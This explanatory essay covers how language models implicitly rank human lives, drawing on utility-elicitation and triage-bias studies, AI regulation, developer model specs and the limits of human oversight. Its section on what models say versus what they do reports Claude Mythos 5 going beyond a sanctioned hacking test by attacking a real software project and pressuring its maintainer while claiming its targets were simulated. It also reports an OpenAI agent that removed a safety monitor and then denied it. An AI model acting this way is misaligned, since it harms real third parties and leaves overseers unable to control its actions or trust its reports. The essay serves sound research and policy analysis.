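Anthropic sued, and the first rulings were mixed. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. After that ruling, other agencies could use Claude, but the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its contracts. Anthropic had not asked either court to make the military accept the company's limits, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another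 supplier.

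## How general AI models weigh lives

People now use Claude and other language models to assess patients and help choose targets, although nobody designed these models to ration anything. Developers write general rules for how the models should behave, but they don't write a table of weights like the one for lung transplants. Any ranking of lives in a language model is therefore implicit, and researchers have to infer it from the model's answers or actions.

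### Exchange rates from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to measure what 23 language models value. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and showed them to each model in pairs. They asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer and allowed only the answers A and B. They sampled 20 answers for each pair they tested, ten with the outcomes in each order, because the order can affect the answer.

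They then assigned each outcome a utility, a number that reflects how readily the model chooses it. A computer adjusts these numbers until they predict the model's answers as well as possible, using this formula:

probability of choosing X over Y = Φ((utility of X − utility of Y) ÷ noise)

The noise term allows for inconsistent answers, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. If two outcomes have equal utility, the formula predicts that the model will choose each half the time. The predicted share for the higher-utility outcome rises to 84% when the gap in utility is as large as the noise, and to 98% when the gap is twice as large.

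For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of the comparisons that the researchers had left out of the fitting, compared with 50% for answers chosen at random.

To compare lives, the researchers varied both the number of people saved and their nationality. They fitted a curve for each country:

utility of saving N people = a × ln(N) + b

The logarithm means that going from 1 person to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of people whose rescue has equal utility. For example, here are two imaginary models with the noise set to 1:

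| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses 1 Japanese person over 1 American | 84% of the time | 84% of the time |
| Utility gap | 1 | 1 |
| Chooses 10 Americans over 1 American | 84% of the time | 98% of the time |
| Utility gap | 1 | 2 |
| Americans equal to 1 Japanese person | 10 | about 3 |

Both models favour one Japanese person over one American equally often. But model A's choices depend less on the number of people, so it takes more Americans to offset that preference. A high exchange rate can therefore come from low sensitivity to the number of lives as well as from a strong preference for one nationality.

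Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. It valued lives from Nigeria most, followed by Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. It would trade about 20 American lives for one Nigerian life. The researchers note that GPT-4o may deny preferring any country's people if asked directly.

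### What the question leaves out

These figures and criticism of them spread widely online. The prompt describes each option as an observation about the world. It does not state what will happen to the people in the other option, or that the model is deciding whom to save. A model might rate a Nigerian patient's recovery as better news than an American's on the assumption that the Nigerian had worse medical care, without valuing the Nigerian's life more.

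Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. Their prompt doesn't specify what the world is like beforehand, so a model that assumed cancer had already been cured might assign little utility to news of a cure.

One critic reran the nationality and religion experiments with a reworded question, and the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much weaker. Other researchers gave GPT-4o the option of a neutral answer, and its responses then consistently treated lives as equal regardless of nationality. Bigman and Gray had made a similar objection to the Moral Machine.

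The neutral answers are good evidence against GPT-4o holding a firm ranking of nationalities. They are less reassuring about an AI agent that has one helicopter and two groups of injured people, because it must choose one group. If the groups were equal in size, urgency and distance, an impartial agent would choose at random. GPT-4o's forced choices were not random, although in a real emergency, differences in urgency or distance would probably outweigh a weak preference for one nationality.

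Critics also questioned the effect of the order in which the options are presented. If a model always answers A, averaging over both orders gives each option 50%, which the method counts as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues defend this by arguing that a person with no preference might also always pick the first option. This seems reasonable for a model that always answers A, but it doesn't address how the wording of the question affects the answers.

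### From a school essay to a Reddit post

Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put the questions after long passages of computer code. The utilities barely changed. But these tests compared whole lists of outcomes, including pairs that almost any model will rank the same way in every language, such as a kayak above an asteroid impact. The order of the lives on a list can therefore change while the list stays stable overall.

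*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) compared how five models ranked 50 outcomes when asked directly and when the question was part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The overall rankings in any two settings had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. For outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two least similar settings averaged 0.71, the lowest of the six subjects. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception, with a correlation of 0.96 on that same measure.

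The exchange rates varied more across settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. The monetary value of a life varied by a factor of 1.89. Trhlik and colleagues divide one utility by another rather than comparing numbers of people, so their results cannot be used directly to correct GPT-4o's rate of 10 to 1. Their method also produces very large shifts when a utility is close to zero, so the typical figures are more informative than the extreme ones.

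In one result, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking depended heavily on the setting. For six of seven world regions, the model ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death when the setting was the school essay. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

The setting may have changed the models' predictions of what the user wanted to read, rather than any values they may have. Trhlik and colleagues leave this open. Either way, a safety test that uses the bare question could fail to detect how a model ranks lives when it is writing something else.

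The pattern persists in newer models. The blogger Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, applied a similar method to later models and also compared races and sexes. *Are AI models racist?* reports that GPT-5 valued white people's lives at about a twentieth of other people's. Only Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, valued lives roughly equally across race and sex, which Arctotherium believed was deliberate. The objections to forced choices apply here too, so the one-twentieth figure is not a good estimate of what GPT-5 would do in an emergency.

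### The Moral Machine in other languages

Researchers have also tested language models on the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas. Takemoto (2024) found that the preferences of four models, including GPT-4, broadly matched those of the website's human visitors for sparing people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but were often more extreme. In a larger study of 52 models, Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) found that bigger open models came closer to the human answers, while updates to a model did not consistently bring it closer.

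Answers also depend on the language of the question. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) questioned five models in ten languages and found that their biases differed by language. Some models, especially Meta's Llama 3, preferred to save fewer people. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 19 models and more than 100 languages in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. They measured six preferences, including those for the young and for people of higher status, and compared them with the preferences of human visitors from places where people speak each language. How closely a model matched the humans varied considerably between languages.

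These studies mostly measure success by how closely a model's answers match human ones, which is a questionable standard. German law would bar a robotaxi's crash software from using a model that shared the human visitors' strong preference for the young.

Variation between languages is a problem under almost any standard. If an emergency service in Brussels used a model to rank calls, a patient's place in the queue should not depend on whether the operator typed in French or Dutch.

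### One patient, 32 descriptions

Omar and colleagues tested nine language models on a more realistic task, giving them 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different descriptions of the patient's background. The medical details stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the recommendations had to come from the description. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 and, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, produced more than 1.7 million recommendations.

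The models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients. A patient's background also sometimes changed how urgent the models rated their need for care. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models more often directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for others. All nine models showed these patterns.

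If a hospital has one scanner, recommending it more readily for rich patients makes poor patients wait longer. The extra care doesn't always help the patients who get it, since an unnecessary invasive procedure can injure them. The models assessed patients separately, so the study did not measure how they would choose between two patients who needed the same scanner. The study is still stronger evidence than the exchange rates, because hospitals might ask a model for this kind of recommendation and nobody asked the models to rank people.

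American rules cover only part of the problem, because section 92.210, which bars discrimination through decision tools, does not mention income or homelessness.

Hospitals may still have reason to use language models. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) later found, in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, that the models coped better than conventional machine learning with missing data and with patients unlike those in the training data. This is an advantage in emergency departments, which often have to work with incomplete records. But they also found biases across combinations of sex and race, which a test of either characteristic alone could miss.

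### What models say and what they do

Developers can change a model's answers fairly easily. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another language model played the citizens. Agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Recent evidence is discouraging about whether such training also changes what a model does when it can act.

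In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted.

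The institute then recreated the situation in simulations. In some versions, the researchers told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also asked the model directly about the same situations. It often answered that an attack would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked when placed in those situations.

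While attacking, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were only part of the simulation, and gave invalid arguments for this. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would remain if they believed the situation was real.

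This incident shows that a model can give the right answer about harm and then act against it, although nobody's life was at stake and Mythos 5 was not choosing between victims. A regulator who asked a model whether it treats all lives equally would learn little about how it would assign ambulances, even if its answer were perfect.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the people involved as simulated. This advice is especially relevant to rationing. Researchers can't ethically let an untested model choose between real patients, so nearly all evidence on how agents ration care will have to come from simulations. A developer could otherwise dismiss every bad result by arguing that the model had described the patients as simulated.

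Conversely, a model can state a preference that has no visible effect on its work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared the quality of models' work for outcomes they had ranked high and low, including saving 60 people from various countries. In 8,400 blind comparisons, more than half of them ties, the models did no better work for the outcomes they preferred. Many of the gaps in utility between outcomes were large, so the choice of outcomes probably does not explain the result.

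This is a reason not to interpret the exchange rates as motives, but it doesn't settle how a model would allocate scarce help. A doctor who liked one patient more than another might treat both equally well and still give the last bed to the one they preferred.

Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But these questions still tested the models' answers rather than their actions.

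### Agents that hand out scarce help

Few researchers have tested agents that actually distribute something. In *The Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), 20 models assigned tasks to simulated people, some of whom would produce more than others. Most models favoured total output even when this led to severe inequality. Attempts at social influence and limits on answer length easily changed the assignments. An agent that ranked patients this way might send help wherever it would save the most people and keep passing over a remote village.

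No published study appears to have derived an exchange rate between lives from an agent's actions. One could do so by putting an agent in charge of a simulated rescue helicopter and giving it pairs of emergencies that differ only in the victims' nationality. An impartial agent would send the helicopter to each nationality about half the time. Detecting a 55% to 45% preference would take about 800 pairs at the usual statistical standards, which would be easy to run in a simulation.

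The researchers could then change the number of victims. If the agent rescued one Japanese person and left two equally injured Americans, it would be counting the Japanese life at least twice as heavily as each American life, by the same reasoning as for a car passing a cyclist. The researchers would need to scatter these cases among hundreds of routine calls so that the agent would be less likely to treat them as a test.

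## Rules for general AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Suppose a general AI agent, one that acts to pursue goals across many kinds of task, runs dispatch for a city's ambulance service. The agent reads transcripts of emergency calls, ranks the callers and sends the ambulances. One night it has one ambulance left and two callers, a 74-year-old man with chest pain four minutes away and a 30-year-old woman hurt in a car crash nine minutes away. Some law applies to this agent, but most of it covers testing, records and supervision rather than which caller should get the ambulance first.

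### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though many of its duties apply later. It regulates most AI systems according to the purpose their makers intend. It bans a few practices and classifies a longer list of uses, set out in Annex III, as high-risk. Point 5(d) of that list (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024) includes systems for classifying emergency calls, for dispatching police, firefighters and medical aid, and for triaging emergency patients, so the ambulance agent would almost certainly be high-risk.

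An agent that assigns hospital beds is a less certain case. Sorting patients as they arrive at an emergency department is triage, but choosing which ward patient gets the last intensive care bed may not be emergency triage in the Act's sense. Another entry, point 5(a), covers software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. In its examples, the European Commission counts software that checks eligibility for mammograms as high-risk, but not software that only identifies people who need preventive care, even though someone it overlooks may never get an invitation.

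The provider of a high-risk system must assess its risks, check its training data for bias, keep logs, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. For emergency dispatch, the provider normally certifies its own compliance. An outside body must examine the software only if another law requires it, as with many medical devices. None of these duties prohibits a system from weighing lives against each other or using a caller's age.

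The duties have also not started. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved their start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover targeting software. Vehicles remain largely under the approval rules for cars, though the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new approval rules. The software that steers a driverless ambulance would therefore fall mainly under vehicle law, while the agent that decides where to send the ambulance would fall mainly under the AI Act.

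The Act is based on intended use, which makes it hard to apply to general models that developers sell for almost any purpose. Under the Act, whoever turns a general system to a high-risk use becomes its provider, so the ambulance service could take on duties it has little ability to fulfil. Draft guidelines from 2026 extend the high-risk category to any system with a module that has a high-risk use, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains. A hospital agent that orders supplies, schedules cleaners and triages emergency patients would therefore have to meet the requirements in full.

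Developers of the most powerful models have separate duties to manage "systemic risks". The EU's code of practice for these risks focuses on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and does not cover decisions about who gets an ambulance.

### American rules

The United States has no equivalent of point 5(d). Section 92.210, the federal rule against discrimination through patient care decision tools, would cover a hospital's use of an agent. It would also cover an ambulance service that receives federal health money and uses one for clinical decisions, but perhaps not a police call centre that sends ambulances. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device according to its intended use, so a developer that does not market a general agent for triage can usually avoid review.

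A White House memorandum of April 2025 directed federal agencies, including the one that runs veterans' hospitals, to test AI before using it as a principal basis for decisions about people's safety, to monitor it, and to provide human oversight.

State laws cover other parts of the problem. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional, not software alone, to decide whether an insurer may refuse to cover treatment as medically unnecessary. The requirement does not apply to a hospital choosing between patients. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, and bans systems built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. An implicit ranking that nobody intended would not breach that ban.

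Another California law, SB 53, makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks partly by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Deaths spread across separate incidents would not meet that threshold, even if an agent caused 60 in a year by regularly sending ambulances late to one neighbourhood.

### What developers tell their models

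The most detailed instructions an agent has about harm may therefore come from its developer. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the new version's five main values as faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimizing harm means keeping to firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The Spec does not appear to include a rule for choosing between two people in danger.

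OpenAI's Model Spec does have absolute limits. The previous version ruled out any use of the company's models for war crimes, terrorism, mass surveillance or the creation of nuclear and biological weapons (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found these limits unchanged. They would bar an agent from helping with an atrocity, but they include no guidance on rationing.

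The 2025 version also instructed models to do nothing by default when two of its highest-ranking rules conflict. That is sensible if the alternative is deleting someone's files, but in ambulance dispatch it leaves both callers without an ambulance.

Under another passage, a model should not reinterpret its highest rules even if a message warns that thousands of people will die unless it does. The effect is a little like that of Germany's ban on sacrificing one person to save several, though OpenAI is concerned with manipulation rather than dignity, since anyone can type such a warning. The drawback is that an agent might keep to a rule in the rare case where the warning is true.

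OpenAI relies mostly on having agents ask before they take high-stakes actions. Under the 2025 version of its Model Spec, an agent agrees with its user on which goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an example from the new version in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. An ambulance service could similarly have its agent ask a dispatcher before diverting an ambulance already on its way to someone.

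The new version also instructs models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even if a task looks like a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, often reasoning that its targets were simulated, which shows why a developer would want such a rule. Mowshowitz argues that the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects. He also regrets that OpenAI moved the general duty to control side effects down to a level that users can override.

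OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company leaves so much to its customers. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. So an ambulance service that uses an OpenAI model can largely set its own priorities, within the law and the red lines.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's new constitution* acknowledges that firm rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but argues that they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic therefore sets only a few "hard constraints", including bans on helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties and on helping to "kill or disempower" humanity, in the words of Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026).

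The January 2026 version, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, treats these constraints as limits on Claude's own actions, not as goals. Claude must never help with a biological attack, but the constraints do not require it to always act to prevent one. It can therefore obey all the constraints at once by refusing to act. Anthropic adds that refusing is not automatically safe in other respects, which is clearly true of an ambulance dispatcher.

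In all other cases, Claude is to weigh how likely a harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, and how many people it would affect. The document gives no formula for trading some lives against others, but it suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message in a given context and ask which response policy would be best overall. This method deals with statistical lives, and it suits setting a dispatch policy better than choosing between two callers already on the line.

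The current *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, but the company wrote it for its general-access models and says some specialized models do not fully fit it. Anthropic's customers must also follow a usage policy. Goa reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (2026) that the policy's November 2026 revision tightened the rules on weapons software and AI-controlled hardware.

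Publishing these documents lets outsiders compare how a model behaves with how its developer intended it to behave. But no regulator has to approve the documents, and both companies concede that their models do not always follow them. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed a week before the new Spec appeared that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Whether trained principles carry over

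A developer cannot train an agent on every emergency it might face, so written principles are useful only if they affect its behaviour in new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

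The researchers also tried training the model directly on cases like those in the test. This improved its score on the test but not its results in separate audits. The same might happen if a regulator published 200 sample emergencies and asked developers to pass them. Their agents might handle the samples impartially but handle other emergencies no better than before. Secret test cases that are very different from the published ones would be more informative.

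The experiments did not involve rationing. An agent that has learned to be honest and to leave safety controls alone may still send help sooner to callers who describe their symptoms fluently, because this does not look like misbehaviour.

### Why cars and ventilators were easier

Germany's parliament could write a rule for unavoidable crashes because the purpose of a driverless car was already clear. A general agent has no fixed use, so the same model can draft emails and rank emergency calls. If a dispatcher pastes ten calls into an office assistant and asks which is most urgent, the assistant is doing triage that no provider has declared.

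Regulators also have no list of an agent's inputs to inspect. Federal officials could read Tennessee's triage plan and object to a line about dementia, but an agent receives whatever the caller says, including hints about age, class and nationality, and may look up the address or earlier calls.

The third difference is who is in charge. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority can revoke a car's permit, and one network runs the American transplant list. The company that trained the model, the firm that built the dispatch software and the service that uses it would share responsibility for the ambulance agent, and several authorities would supervise them. The Digital Omnibus gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but the office does not license agents. The developer may also replace the model several times a year, and each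 new version could rank callers differently.

### Five ways to regulate the ambulance agent

| Approach | What it could mean for the ambulance service |
|---|---|
| Ban the tradeoff | The agent may not rank callers, or may not divert an ambulance from one caller to another |
| Ban certain inputs | The agent may not use a caller's age, sex, disability or nationality |
| Require a human decision | A dispatcher must approve each assignment |
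| Publish and approve the weights | The agent must apply a public priority formula that an authority has approved |
| Audit outcomes | An outside body measures how long different groups wait and how many survive |

A ban on the tradeoff works best when an action is irreversible and the alternative is tolerable. If an agent has no power to disconnect a ventilator, a hidden preference cannot lead it to do so, and nobody needs to understand its reasoning. But dispatchers cannot avoid ranking people when ambulances are short. Sending help in the order of the calls also ranks people, since it favours whoever reaches a phone first. A ban on diverting ambulances would be worse, because a crew on its way to a broken wrist would have to drive past a child who had stopped breathing.

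Regulators could instead ban general agents from dispatch and leave the work to people and simpler software. Such a ban would be much easier to state, but patients would be worse off if agents did the job better, and it would be hard to enforce against a dispatcher who uses an office AI assistant.

Banning inputs is more practical than it seems. When Omar and colleagues changed only the description of a patient's background, nine language models changed their recommendations. Software that deleted such descriptions before they reached the agent would remove that source of bias. It could not remove clues in the rest of the call, such as an accent or a mention of a care home. Age also matters medically, since chest pain is more worrying at 74 than at 24, and an agent that ignored it would send some ambulances to the wrong person. Auditors also need the banned information to check whether the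 ban is working. The Digital Omnibus helps by extending the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick notes.

### Whether human oversight works

The case for requiring a human decision is that a dispatcher can notice what a transcript leaves out, answer for the choice and switch the agent off. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on this idea and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He argued that such policies also make things worse, because they give governments an excuse to use faulty algorithms and shift blame to the staff who operate them. He proposed that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

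Later experiments mostly support him. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Advice from a good program raised this by about 3 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. One of the biased programs tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Showing the clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the program barely helped them spot the bias.

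The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported a similar result in 2025. In the experiment, 1,400 professionals in hiring and banking followed a discriminatory program's advice as often as a fair one's. Neither experiment involved dispatchers, who usually have less time to think.

The results also suggest when oversight can help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better. Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that wrong advice misled people less if they made their own judgment before seeing it. Doing this in a dispatch system would add work, because the dispatcher would have to assess every call twice.

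Even a careful reviewer can add more errors than she removes. Suppose an agent ranks 500 calls a day and gets 10 wrong. A dispatcher corrects 5 of these errors but wrongly changes 3% of the 490 correct rankings, which adds about 15 errors. The service then makes about 20 errors a day instead of 10. Her review helps only if she wrongly changes fewer than about 1% of the correct rankings.

### Public weights and outside audits

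The American transplant system publishes how much each factor counts in ranking patients waiting for lungs, so those who lose out can see why and object. A language model contains no such table of factors, but an ambulance service could use an agent to collect the facts and a fixed, public formula to rank callers.

The agent would still have discretion in how it fills in the form. Suppose the formula gives 8 points for severe breathing difficulty and 3 for mild. If two callers both say they cannot catch their breath, and the agent records one as severe and the other as mild, their scores will differ by 5 points even though the weights are the same. An authority would have to check how the agent fills in the form as well as approve the formula. It also could not write a formula in advance for every choice a general agent might face.

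Auditing outcomes avoids these problems because it measures whom the service helps, regardless of what happens inside the model. It is also the only one of the five approaches that could directly detect an implicit tradeoff. The main objection is that the evidence comes after people have been harmed, and it accumulates slowly because deaths are rare. If 10% of cardiac arrest patients survived in one half of a city and 8% in the other, detecting the difference would take about 3,200 cardiac arrests in each half, at the usual statistical standards. A city with 800 cardiac arrests a year would need eight years, by which time the developer would have replaced the model many times.

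An auditor could get an answer much faster from waiting times. If waits typically vary by four minutes, the auditor could detect an average difference of 20 seconds from about 2,300 calls in each half of the city. A service with 500 calls a day would collect the calls from both halves in nine days. The auditor would still have to adjust for distance and traffic, and decide how large a difference is acceptable.

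Developers already run a form of audit. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. These tests are less useful for triage, where the company has left the ranking to its customers.

### Agents that follow the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argue instead that agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break important laws, even if their users order them to. The law would place duties directly on the agents without giving them rights. Language models can now read statutes themselves, whereas legal scholars used to assume that programmers would have to translate each one into code.

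This suits an agent with no fixed use, because its duties would change with its task. It would apply disability law when ranking patients in an American hospital and the rule of proportionality when planning a strike. A corrupt official could not use it to deny ambulances to a political opponent's district.

However, existing law does not settle every tradeoff an agent might face. There is no agreed number of acceptable deaths under the proportionality rule, and American regulators have not settled whether a hospital may consider expected years of life. An agent that filled such gaps with its own interpretation would be making the tradeoff itself, and its choice would carry more authority because it seemed to apply the law. In Germany, an agent following the Basic Law would not disadvantage a disabled patient, but since the Federal Constitutional Court annulled section 5c, no triage statute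 specifies which of two patients should get the last bed.
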